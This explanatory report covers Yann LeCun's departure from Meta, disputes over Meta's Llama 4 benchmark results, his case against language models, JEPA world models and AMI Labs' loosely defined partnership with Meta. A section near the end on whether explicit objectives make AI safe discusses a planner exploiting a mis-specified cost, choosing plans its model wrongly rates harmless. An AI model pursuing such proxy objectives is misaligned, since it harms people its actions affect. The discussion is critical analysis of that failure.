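# Yann LeCun's departure from Meta and the partnership between Meta and his startup, AMI Labs

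## Why LeCun left Meta

Yann LeCun is a French-born computer scientist who worked at Meta from December 2013 to the end of 2025. He founded the company's Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR), directed it for five years and then served as Meta's chief AI scientist for seven. On 19 November 2025 he announced that he would leave to start a company and that Meta would be its partner. The company, AMI Labs in Paris, is trying to build world models, which are learned models that predict how a situation will change, including in response to an action, so that a system can plan. LeCun regards world models as the way to human-level AI. He does not think that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Meta's own chatbot, will reach that level.

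LeCun was well known before he joined Meta. At Bell Labs, which he joined in 1988, he developed convolutional neural networks, a design that let computers recognise images. According to Smith's *The rise of Yann LeCun* (2025), bank machines using his system for reading handwritten digits at one point processed 10% to 20% of all cheques in the United States. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), Manyika likens the award's standing to that of a Nobel Prize in computer science. LeCun has also taught at New York University since 2003.

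A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train mainly to predict the next piece of a text. The model scores every option in a fixed vocabulary. LeCun explained in a July 2026 talk that this works because the choices are finite, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026). After "the cat sat on the", the word "mat" gets a high score and "parliament" a low one. The software adds a likely word to the text and repeats the step, which can produce an email or a computer program. Further training usually teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems.

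FAIR built the first versions of Llama, Meta's family of LLMs up to 2025, but it was not a product group. Its researchers often worked on problems with no immediate commercial use. Heise's *Confirmed* describes FAIR's Paris offices, where researchers tried to recognise whole sentences from brain activity and a robot dog roamed around learning to tidy up. FAIR also produced PyTorch, a programming library for building neural networks. More than half of the people who wrote the original Llama paper left Meta within months of publishing it. A separate organisation, GenAI, took on turning the models into products.

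### Meta's AI reorganization in 2025

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Smith writes that the model fell short of expectations and trailed those of OpenAI and Google, and that a dispute over its benchmark scores made matters worse. Outsiders could not reproduce Meta's published results on these standard tests, which developers use to compare models, and critics accused the team of gaming the tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle of Meta attributed the discrepancies to differences between cloud services, according to Particle News, a news aggregator.

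In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI systems. Smith and an Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal both give that price. Other press accounts give figures from $14 billion to $15 billion, which seem to be rounded.

Through the deal, Meta hired Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer and head of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun, who had reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, now reported to Wang. Meta also recruited Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create OpenAI's GPT-4, as the new division's chief scientist, according to Engadget's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist is leaving the company after 12 years*. LeCun kept his own chief scientist title, but Zhao led the research that Meta wanted done quickly.

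In the autumn, Meta began cutting AI jobs, including some at FAIR. AP's *Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun to leave Meta* puts the total at roughly 600. Earlier that year, former employees had told Fortune that the lab was "dying a slow death". According to Engadget, Bloomberg reported that LeCun had trouble getting resources for his projects while the company focused on models that could compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

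The Financial Times first reported on 11 November that LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave and was in early talks to raise money. Eight days later he confirmed it in public posts and in a memo to Meta's staff.

### What LeCun said about leaving

In a warm announcement, LeCun wrote that his startup would continue the Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) research programme he had pursued at FAIR and New York University. He said it would aim at "systems that understand the physical world, have persistent memory, can reason" and plan long sequences of actions. The reason he gave for doing this outside Meta was that an independent company could give the work a wider effect, since it would have uses across the economy, some of which overlapped with Meta's commercial interests and many of which did not.

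LeCun said he was "extremely grateful" to Mark Zuckerberg, Andrew Bosworth, Chris Cox and Mike Schroepfer for supporting FAIR and the AMI programme. Wang's absence from the list means little, since LeCun was thanking people for several years of support and Wang had arrived only five months before. In a LinkedIn post covered by The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*, he called FAIR's impact "spectacular" and its creation his proudest non-technical achievement. Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) reported, citing a person familiar with the plans, that Meta was still working out the details of the partnership.

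Within weeks he spoke more bluntly, at first about the industry as a whole. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying at a December conference that Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized" by generative AI and that anyone who wanted to do his kind of research had to leave the area. In a mid-December podcast interview, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), he called the plan to reach superintelligence by training LLMs more and more "complete bullshit".

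In January 2026, LeCun discussed Meta in a long interview with the Financial Times. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* is the fullest account of the interview in another outlet. LeCun said Llama 4's published results "were fudged a little bit", with the team using different models for different benchmarks. He said Zuckerberg "was really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", and sidelined the whole GenAI organization. LeCun added that many people had left and many more would.

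LeCun called Wang "young" and "inexperienced". He acknowledged that Wang learned fast and knew what he didn't know, but said Wang had no experience with research, how to practise it, or what would attract or repel a researcher. He said of the new reporting line, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." He also blamed the product teams of the Llama years, saying they had passed over FAIR's newer ideas for what was safe and proven. He said staying at Meta had become "politically difficult".

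LeCun could speak from experience about his own manager, his own budget and the mood among researchers, but apparently not about the Llama 4 tests. He has said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's LLMs after the first Llama, and the notes to a later interview, in French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, put his technical influence on Llama at "zero". He said "fudged" as a very senior colleague, not as someone who ran the tests, and The Decoder doesn't report how he knew. He also had an interest in the matter, because he was raising money for a company whose whole pitch is that the LLM builders are on the wrong track.

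Al-Dahle's earlier explanation doesn't settle it either. Differences between cloud services could explain why an outsider got worse answers than Meta did from the same model, but not why the scores would have come from more than one model, as LeCun alleged.

### Which explanation fits

LeCun has given three reasons for leaving: he disagreed with Meta about research, he had lost standing inside the company, and the applications of his work were outside Meta's business. He has emphasized different reasons on different occasions.

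The disagreement about research is the best-supported reason, partly because it was on record before he left. Earlier in 2025 he said on a podcast that scaling up LLMs would not by itself produce human-level AI, and he advised young researchers to "absolutely not work on LLMs". In the January interview he described Meta's new recruits as "completely LLM-pilled" and said that many people there, perhaps including Wang, would have liked him to keep quiet about LLMs being a dead end. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he said much the same more calmly. He told the audience that Zuckerberg and Meta's technology chief had backed his research, but that through 2025 the company focused intensely on catching up with rivals on LLMs, believing that scale alone would be enough.

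The evidence that LeCun left because he had lost standing is mostly what happened to him: a new manager, a second chief scientist, cuts at FAIR, and trouble getting resources. His phrase "politically difficult" also suggests this, as does his remark about not telling him what to do, which is hard to read as anything but wounded pride. However, LeCun had given up the directorship of FAIR in 2018, so Wang did not take a laboratory away from him, and Particle News reports him saying that Wang was not directing his work. Zuckerberg's support is still compatible with the shortage of resources, since a chief executive can think well of a research programme and give the computers to somebody else.

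The commercial reason is the polite one, but it deserves to be taken seriously because LeCun repeated it in July 2026, in more detail and long after he had stopped being polite. He said that the near-term uses of world models are in controlling factories, engines and other complex systems, while Meta is in the business of connecting people. This doesn't explain the timing well, since Meta was no more an industrial supplier in 2020 than in 2025. Perhaps the question of customers arose only once the research was close enough to use. The simpler reading is that Meta's turn to LLMs came first and cost LeCun his influence, and the poor commercial fit then made a separate company more attractive than a marginal role at Meta.

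### Meta's AI under Wang

LeCun's low opinion of the new leadership can be compared with its first model, Muse Spark, which Wang's team spent nine months building and released on 8 April 2026. Meta described it as a major upgrade over Llama 4 (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, 2026). Writing in Fortune, Kahn (2026) judged from Meta's own figures that it was competitive with the leading models on many tasks but did not beat them across the board. Artificial Analysis, an outside firm that had early access, reached a similar conclusion in *Muse Spark* (2026). The model scored 52 on the firm's Intelligence Index, behind only the best models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

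The larger test came on 12 October 2026, when Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) presents them as the product of a "ground-up overhaul" begun fourteen months earlier. They are built for agents, software that carries out long tasks on a user's behalf. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) reports mixed results in comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

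| Test | What it measures | Muse Wonder Full | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | Legal documents that must meet every criterion | 13.1% | GPT-6 Astra, 8.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Long-running software projects | 57.5% | Claude Opus 5.5, 46.3% |
| ProgramBench | Rebuilding a complete program from scratch | 59% | Claude Opus 5.5, 70.5% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite of many tests | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |

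Opus 5.5 also won on a health benchmark and on one for operating a computer. Some of Meta's wins deserve less weight because Meta ran the rival models itself on a "best-effort" basis, possibly without the prompts and tools that suit them best. Meta also warns that the SWE-Marathon figures are not a controlled comparison. The composite index is better evidence because Artificial Analysis runs the tests. It covers knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, though the firm concedes in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that the index may not apply to every use.

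Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, places Muse Wonder behind only Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and roughly level with GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini-4-Argon. That ranking did not stand still for long. On 28 October Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had taken first place on a new version of its index. (Scores from the old and new versions don't mix, and Raschka, who keeps a gallery of them, lists the two separately.)

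After the Llama 4 affair, it also matters whether Meta trained its new models to the tests. Meta compared scores on the kinds of task it had targeted in the later stages of training with scores on kinds it had not. It reported that Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than expected from the record of an earlier model, Muse Spark 1.3. Meta chose both sets of tasks, so this is mild reassurance at best. The outside scores are stronger evidence that Meta did not repeat the Llama 4 affair with Muse Wonder.

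Wang, whom LeCun had called "inexperienced", led the team that took Meta from an embarrassing release to near the front of the field in about eighteen months. If LeCun meant that Wang could not run a competitive LLM effort, he was wrong. His stated criticism was narrower, that Wang did not know how research works or what drives researchers away. That could still be true, because a company can build an excellent LLM while losing the people who wanted to build something else. About the offers of up to $100 million with which Meta had lured researchers from rivals, LeCun said only that the future would tell. The results so far favour Meta, although nobody can separate the recruits' contribution from that of a gigawatt-scale data centre.

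LeCun's forecast of departures is harder to assess because he gave no number or date, and it is unclear whom he meant. The subheading of Small's *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'* (2026) presents Wang as the cause of a coming exodus, but in The Decoder's account the remark directly follows LeCun's description of how Zuckerberg sidelined the GenAI organization. These readings involve different groups of people with different reasons to leave. Several of the best-known losses also came before the interview, including most of the original Llama authors and Joëlle Pineau, a founding member of FAIR and Meta's vice president of AI research, who left some months before LeCun did. The October 2025 job cuts were dismissals, so they do not count as researchers choosing to leave. Wang stayed, and was still chief AI officer when Meta launched its personal agent in September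 2026, as reported in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Without a count of resignations since January 2026, the forecast cannot be checked, but any wave of departures did not stop Meta from shipping Muse Wonder.

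## LeCun's argument that language models are a dead end

LeCun acknowledges that LLMs can do a lot. In a September 2026 keynote at ECCV, a computer vision conference, he said that AI could write code, do mathematics, pass the bar exam and win mathematical olympiads, according to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), an edited Chinese transcript. He also told Manyika he had no doubt that machines would one day match people in every domain, but he denies that scaling up LLMs will get them there.

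Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. LeCun judges it by how quickly a system learns a new task and how wide a range of tasks it can learn that way, not by its stored knowledge or practised skills. He told the ECCV audience that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while companies with billions of hours of driving recordings still have no car that can drive itself everywhere.

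LeCun argues that LLMs will never learn like this, mainly because text carries too little information about the physical world, errors accumulate over a long output, and LLMs do not plan by predicting the results of actions.

### Text and the physical world

LeCun supports the first premise by comparing the bytes in an LLM's training text with the bytes that reach a four-year-old through the eyes. His figures have changed over the years. The table shows the figures he gave the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 and those in the ECCV keynote.

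| | March 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Total text | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | about 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Flow through both optic nerves | 20 million bytes a second | 2 million bytes a second |
| Child's total | about 10¹⁵ bytes | about 10¹⁴ bytes |

The transcript's figure of 60,000 waking hours for the child must be wrong, since four years contain only about 35,000 hours. LeCun probably said 16,000, the number he used in 2024. The child's total is then 2 million bytes per second × 3,600 seconds per hour × 16,000 hours, or 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The text, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read, comes to 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) × 3 bytes per token, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

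In the 2024 version of the comparison, the child had taken in about fifty times as much data as the LLM. The amounts are equal in the 2026 version, so the comparison no longer shows that there is too little text. LeCun still draws that conclusion, but it now depends on what the data contains. He told his Paris audience in July that video is redundant but full of evidence about how objects move and fall, The Next Web reported. That is plausible, though redundancy also means that a byte of video usually adds less information than a byte of text. People born blind also develop human intelligence with almost none of this visual data, so the quantity of it can't be essential.

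LeCun argues that training LLMs on video as well wouldn't make up for the limits of text, because their way of predicting doesn't carry over. An LLM can assign a probability to every word in its finite vocabulary, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video. Developers have tried cutting frames into small squares and treating these like words. "Frankly, it doesn't work that well," he said in LeCun and Manyika. When a camera pans across a room, the model can't predict what will come into view, so it produces a blurry average of the possibilities.

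Most researchers who build world models have not accepted LeCun's argument. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 works, of which 163 built a system. A hundred of those systems generate images or video directly, while only five use JEPA, LeCun's alternative. The survey left out work that only learns representations, which lowers the JEPA count. The generated worlds have faults LeCun would expect, such as objects that vanish and shapes that drift over time. But the survey also found a weakness common to every approach, including JEPA, which is that hardly any of the systems let a user look up the state of an object, as an ordinary simulator does.

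### Errors in long outputs

Because an LLM builds on its own earlier output, LeCun has argued in lectures since 2023 that long answers are doomed. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere wrong, with no way back. If the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand:

- at 1,000 tokens, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37
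- at 10,000 tokens, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000

The arithmetic is right, but both assumptions are doubtful. One is that errors are independent. If a model makes no errors on 90% of problems and gets one token in a hundred wrong on the rest, its average error rate is still one in a thousand. But its chance of a correct 10,000-token answer is about 90%, because the errors are concentrated in a few hard problems.

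If the errors are independent but the system can correct them, it could divide the 10,000 tokens into 100 blocks and test each one. A block of 100 tokens is right with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905. If the test catches every bad block and the system gets four independent attempts at each, all four fail with probability 0.095⁴, or about 0.00008. The whole answer is then right about 99% of the time, and the system does roughly 10% more work.

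Real tests are imperfect, but programmers have test suites and mathematicians have proof checkers, and an LLM can also detect and correct mistakes in its own earlier text. Muse Wonder Full's results on long software projects would be very hard to explain if mistakes could never be corrected. LeCun's concern is stronger where nobody has a good test, as with a long piece of legal or strategic advice.

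### Planning

LeCun's third premise is about how a system chooses what to do. A system with a world model can try out actions internally before taking any. "There's no search in a pure LLM," he told Manyika. He acknowledged that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, but he called this very primitive and said such systems are no longer pure LLMs. He also thinks the search should be over abstract representations instead of words.

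"Pure LLM" doesn't describe the leading products of late 2026. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. This is mostly trial and error, and it works because a failed attempt in software has almost no consequences. A robot carrying a glass can't learn that way for long, because a failed attempt can break the glass. The premise is therefore strongest where actions are expensive or irreversible, and it has little bearing on what people can build around an LLM for work on a computer.

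### How JEPA works

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a 2022 position paper by LeCun, set out his alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). JEPA is meant to learn what can be predicted and ignore details that can't. For example, if someone drops a bottle, it should predict that the bottle will fall and perhaps splash, without trying to predict each droplet.

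1. **Encode the context.** A neural network called an encoder turns what the system can observe, such as the current video frame, into a list of numbers, its representation.
2. **Encode the target.** An encoder does the same for the part that the system has to predict, such as the next frame.
3. **Predict the target's representation.** A second network, the predictor, estimates the target's numbers from the context's numbers. In a world model it also receives the action. Training shrinks the gap between the estimate and the real representation.
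4. **Prevent collapse.** The easiest way to shrink that gap to zero is for the encoder to output the same numbers for everything, which makes prediction perfect and useless. Developers have to add something that rules this out.
5. **Plan.** The system encodes a picture of the goal, runs many possible action sequences through the predictor, and picks the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal.

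The mathematics can be short. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, whose co-authors include LeCun, train their system with two terms:

loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

Here zₜ₊₁ is the representation of the next frame and ẑₜ₊₁ is the prediction of it. SIGReg discourages collapse by adding a penalty that grows as the distribution of the representations, Z, departs from a bell curve spread evenly in all directions. λ sets the weight of this penalty. To plan, the system looks for the actions that minimise ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², the squared distance between the predicted state after H steps and the goal.

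### What the experiments found

FAIR released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025, while LeCun was still at Meta. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained its encoder, which has about a billion parameters, on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each clip and trained the model to predict the representations of the hidden parts. To prevent collapse, they computed the targets with a slowly updated copy of the encoder that the training signal could not alter directly.

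They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video, along with a record of the arm's movements. The resulting model could control arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. It moved the gripper to within 4 cm of a target position and could also pick up objects and put them elsewhere.

For that last task, though, the researchers did part of the planning themselves. They gave the system one picture of the object in the gripper, another of the object near its destination, and a third of the final goal, and they fixed how many steps it would spend on each. V-JEPA 2 therefore shows that planning with representations can control a real arm for short stretches, but not that the system can work out the stages of a job for itself, which clearing a table would require. The team also had to connect the encoder to an LLM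 for the system to answer questions about videos.

LeWorldModel, from March 2026, is much smaller, with 15 million parameters, and trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours. It completes a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which uses a large ready-made image encoder. On Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a block into position, it outperformed DINO-WM, and its success rate was 18% higher than that of PLDM, an earlier JEPA that also learns directly from pixels. DINO-WM did slightly better at moving a cube in three dimensions, and DINO-WM and PLDM both did better on the simplest task, moving between two rooms.

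Maes and colleagues also tested whether the model detected impossible events. Its prediction error rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to another place. A sudden change of colour had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. All the experiments were run in simulation with short plans, and the training recordings had to include the actions. They don't show whether the method would work in an ordinary kitchen.

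LeWorldModel also has the problem that LeCun criticizes in LLMs. Each prediction feeds the next, so errors build up the further ahead it plans. The sensible remedy is to carry out only the first few actions, look at the result and plan again. A coding agent does much the same when it runs its tests.

Balestriero and LeCun (2026) made the most direct comparison with LLMs in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, which appeared on 29 October 2026. They tested whether a model that has only read text arranges captions in the same way as an image model arranges the pictures. For 1,024 captioned images, they found each picture's ten nearest neighbours according to DINOv2, an image model from Meta, and each caption's ten nearest neighbours according to the text model, then measured how far the two sets overlapped. A JEPA with 109 million parameters scored 0.184,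 while Qwen2.5-72B, an LLM about 660 times larger, scored 0.154. JEPA also needed only 21.6 million training samples to reach about the score that next-token prediction, the usual LLM objective, reached on the same corpus with 900 million.

Some coverage went much further. The headline of *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) suggested that LeCun might have proof that an LLM's size does not determine its quality. But the score measures agreement with an image model, not the ability to reason, answer questions or act. Qwen2.5 was also about two years old by then.

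The training texts also affected the score. Two of the three texts for each image came from an image captioner, so they contained information taken from the image itself. In a smaller experiment, Balestriero and LeCun replaced these two with paraphrases generated by a program without access to the images, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060.

The winning model's advantage came from learning from pairs of different texts about the same scene, not from the JEPA design alone. A JEPA that learned from two damaged copies of the same text scored only 0.088, below the 0.111 of a next-token model of the same size trained on the same texts. The result therefore does not show that JEPAs in general beat LLMs. The paper's theory also leaves out world models that predict the results of actions, which are what AMI Labs wants to build.

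### LLM-based systems in late 2026

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the two big open problems in optimization. One solution is an efficient algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The other is a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The disproof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies proofs line by line.

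These results are hard to reconcile with LeCun's argument. He told Manyika that developers can train an LLM on only so many questions, and that it produces nonsense on the long tail of others. A problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades is an extreme example of such a question. He also defines intelligence by what a system does in a situation it has not met before, and here the AI had no existing answer to repeat. The results count against the error formula too, since a single uncorrected mistake is enough to ruin a proof.

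LeCun's reply dates from July, before these results. He said that no company sells a domestic robot and that no machine can do what a ten-year-old, or even a house cat, can do. He repeated the point at ECCV, adding that engineers can already build robots with a cat's physical abilities but can't make them clever enough to use those abilities unaided. He had also told Manyika that mathematical proofs and programs are special because a computer can check them, unlike most things in life, and a system can therefore learn from its own attempts.

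This is a fair defence of the claim that LLMs have not reached human-level intelligence in every domain. It is a weaker argument for JEPA, because no JEPA robot can clear a table either. The lack of such robots might be due to a shortage of data about physical actions, which would hold back any method.

LeCun was wrong if "dead end" means that LLM-based systems would stop producing important new results. He may well be right if he meant only the much narrower claim that training on text will not produce a cat's competence in the physical world. The mathematics of 2026 is not evidence for or against that claim, but the claim supports his advice to stop working on LLMs only for researchers whose goal is physical intelligence.

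### Whether explicit objectives make AI safe

LeCun also says that his kind of system would be controllable and safe. In the 2022 paper, a cost module scores how undesirable a predicted state is. Designers set one part, the intrinsic cost, which training cannot change. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The system chooses the actions with the lowest expected total cost. In later lectures, LeCun called this "objective-driven AI" and proposed adding guardrails that would apply to every task, such as a cost for hurting people. In his view, an LLM has nothing comparable, because its good behaviour comes from training on examples and an unusual prompt can bypass that training.

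The experiments lend this some support. A user can give LeWorldModel a new goal without retraining it, because the goal is separate from the model. With V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues limited each movement of the arm to about 13 cm, so the planner could not choose a larger one. But the software already handles distance as a number, and a rule like "Do not hurt anyone" is much harder to turn into one.

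Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). Byrnes accepts that the design might lead to controllable and kind AI, but only if someone first works out how to write an intrinsic cost that produces those motives. Nobody yet knows how to do this. If the designers get the cost wrong, protecting it from change just preserves the mistake.

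LeWorldModel's planner shows on a small scale how this could happen. It scores only the final state, so a plan that knocks over a glass on the way to the goal can score as well as a careful one if the last frame looks right. A designer could add a penalty for broken glasses, but would then have to consider everything else on the table. The penalty also can't cover anything the representation leaves out. LeWorldModel's representations kept the general layout of a scene but lost finer details, including the exact angle of the gripper. JEPA is designed to discard detail, and some of that detail may matter for safety.

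A more powerful search can make these gaps worse, because a planner that compares thousands of action sequences will tend to find the ones its model wrongly rates as harmless. An explicit objective is easier to inspect and edit than an LLM's behaviour. But LeCun's inference from "controllable" to "safe" requires both the right objective and a world model accurate enough to apply it, and his experiments have tested neither outside simple tasks.

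## What it means that Meta is a "partner"

LeCun founded AMI Labs to take this research beyond simple tasks. He has called Meta a partner since before the startup existed, but neither he nor Meta appears to have explained publicly what the partnership involves.

### AMI Labs as a company

LeCun is the executive chairman of AMI Labs. The chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, a former colleague at Meta who co-founded Nabla, a medical software company. LeCun told MIT Technology Review that he had in some ways hated being a director at FAIR and was no good at managing careers, so he would work on the research and leave daily management to others. He kept his professorship at New York University, where he teaches one class a year.

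Several of the other founders also came from Meta. eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* (2026) lists Laurent Solly, formerly Meta's vice president for Europe, as chief operating officer, and Michael Rabbat, a former director of research science at Meta, as vice president of world models. Saining Xie, the chief science officer, came from Google DeepMind, and the AI researcher Pascale Fung is chief research and innovation officer. heise online's *Nick Clegg and Yann LeCun* also presents Clegg, another former Meta executive, as a founder, but eWeek does not name him.

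According to Fortune, LeCun was in talks with investors in December 2025, before the company had launched, at a valuation of about $3.5 billion. On 10 March 2026 AMI Labs announced that it had raised $1.03 billion in a seed round, a young company's first large sale of shares. Oreskovic (2026) calls it the largest seed round ever in Europe. The only larger seed round worldwide was the $2 billion raised by the American startup Thinking Machines Lab in June 2025.

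The $3.5 billion valuation excludes the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Adding the $1.03 billion raised brings the company's value to about $4.53 billion. If all the money went into new shares, the new investors together own about 23% of the company (1.03 ÷ 4.53).

AMI's *Official launch* (2026) names five lead investors: Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions, which invests Jeff Bezos's money. Many of the other investors, including Toyota Ventures, Samsung, Nvidia and the French group Dassault, have industrial businesses that might use world models. Singapore's Temasek and the French public investor Bpifrance also invested, as did individuals such as Eric Schmidt and Tim Berners-Lee.

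The investors may have to wait a while for a product. AMI Labs was still doing fundamental research in March 2026, according to Sacra, a firm that profiles private companies. It planned to sell businesses access to its models over the internet, along with a version they could run themselves. LeCun hopes for applications in three to five years, according to Global Finance's *Ex-Meta Chief AI Scientist Launches Startup*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he also told Wired the first models would come "quickly". The two timelines can both be right, since a research model can come out years before it is ready for use in a factory.

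### What a partner could be

Companies use "partner" for at least five relationships, and each would leave different evidence.

| Role | Evidence that would establish it | What is known about Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | A place on the list of shareholders, or a stated sum | LeCun said Meta was not one, and AMI Labs does not list it |
| Customer | An order, or a Meta product that uses the technology | LeCun said in January 2026 that Meta could become one |
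| Licensee | A contract granting rights to models, code or patents | LeCun promised "access", without terms |
| Research collaborator | A joint project with named staff, data or papers | LeCun said Meta was interested in some of the results |
| Supplier of computing power | A contract for chips or data-centre time | Neither company is known to have mentioned one |

Other companies have been more specific. SBVA, a South Korean investment firm, announced that it had put €30 million into AMI Labs, about 3% of the round. Gizmodo's *Yann LeCun Leaves Meta to Create ‘Independent Entity’* gives two larger examples from late 2025, when Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI and had special rights to its technology, and Google owned 14% of Anthropic.

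A partnership can also lead to one company joining the other. World Labs, a rival world-model company led by Fei-Fei Li, began working with the chip maker AMD in 2025 on training and running its models on AMD's processors. In September 2026, World Labs (2026) announced that it had signed a definitive agreement to become part of AMD. The purpose of their partnership was public at the start, and they announced when the relationship changed. The public record on Meta and AMI Labs contains neither a description of what they are doing together nor an announcement of a change in their relationship.

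### What LeCun has said about Meta's role

LeCun first named Meta as a partner in his announcement of 19 November 2025. He attributed this to Zuckerberg and other executives' interest in his research but, as Davies (2025) pointed out in *French ‘godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun confirms he is leaving Meta*, did not say what kind of partnership it was. His memo to Meta's staff gave slightly more detail, saying that Meta "will have access to its innovations", meaning the new company's. That sounds like a licence, but he did not say whether Meta would pay or get the technology before others, or whether "access" meant finished models or just early sight of the research. Bloomberg's source said the same day that the details were not final.

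At the AI-Pulse conference in Paris on 4 December, LeCun ruled out one of the five roles, that of investor. *Meta Is a Partner, Not an Investor in AMI* (Kantouar, 2025) reports him as saying that Meta was a partner and was interested in some of the research results. He described the split as something he and Zuckerberg had arrived at together. *Yann LeCun taps European talent for new startup* (Sifted, 2025) quotes him as saying that "he and I both realised" the applications went beyond what Meta was interested in.

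In January 2026 MIT Technology Review asked LeCun whether Meta might be a future customer. He replied that it could be AMI Labs' first client, but that this remained to be seen. He also said the two companies' work did not compete directly, because Meta was concentrating on generative AI and LLMs. His answers were friendly but much less definite than the November memo, which said Meta "will have access."

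LeCun gave Wired another account in March, which eWeek summarises. He said he had told Zuckerberg he could do the work "faster, cheaper, and better" outside Meta, and that Zuckerberg had answered, "OK, we can work together." This makes the departure sound more like LeCun's own proposal than the December version did, though Zuckerberg may have come to accept it. According to eWeek, both companies had indicated they were discussing a partnership. But eWeek quotes only LeCun, and almost everything publicly known about the arrangement comes from him.

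He also told Wired that AMI Labs' models could one day power assistants on Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. He had described the general idea to MIT Technology Review. The glasses would recognise what the wearer is doing and predict the next action in order to help. For example, they might notice that someone assembling a shelf has picked up the wrong screw. Glasses are the most concrete use anyone has suggested for AMI Labs' technology at Meta. But this is only a possibility, and eWeek's account does not show that the two companies were negotiating over a particular product.

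By early December 2026, neither company appears to have announced a signed agreement, a price, licence terms or a joint product. A contract may still exist, since companies often keep such agreements private, and one with a startup that has nothing to sell yet could easily be too small for Meta to have to report to its shareholders. The talks could also have ended without an announcement. The record indicates that LeCun expected Meta to get some kind of access, and that the two sides were still discussing a partnership four months after he first announced one.

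### The agreement with Nabla

According to VKTR, AMI Labs' first disclosed commercial partner was Nabla, whose main product listens to medical appointments and drafts the clinician's notes. Nabla (2025) announced an "exclusive strategic partnership" on 18 December 2025. Nabla would get first access to AMI Labs' world models, which it wanted to use in software that could carry out clinical tasks with some independence and win certification from the US Food and Drug Administration. Nabla hopes a world model could simulate the consequences of a decision and leave a record that a regulator can check, which is difficult with an LLM.

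At the same time, and perhaps in return, Nabla gave up its chief executive. LeBrun was to move to AMI Labs with the support of Nabla's board and remain Nabla's chairman and chief AI scientist. The handover seems to have been slow. *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models* (Groll, Raison and Lebrun, 2026), published on the day of the funding announcement, repeated the promise of first access and still identified LeBrun as Nabla's chief executive.

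This is considerably more than anyone has disclosed about Meta. Nabla has said that it will get first access to the technology and how it will use it. But it did not publish a price or an end date, or explain what "exclusive" covers. The word presumably applies only to healthcare, since a fully exclusive deal would rule out a partnership with Meta. In that case, Nabla's first access would not conflict with any use of the technology in Meta's smart glasses.

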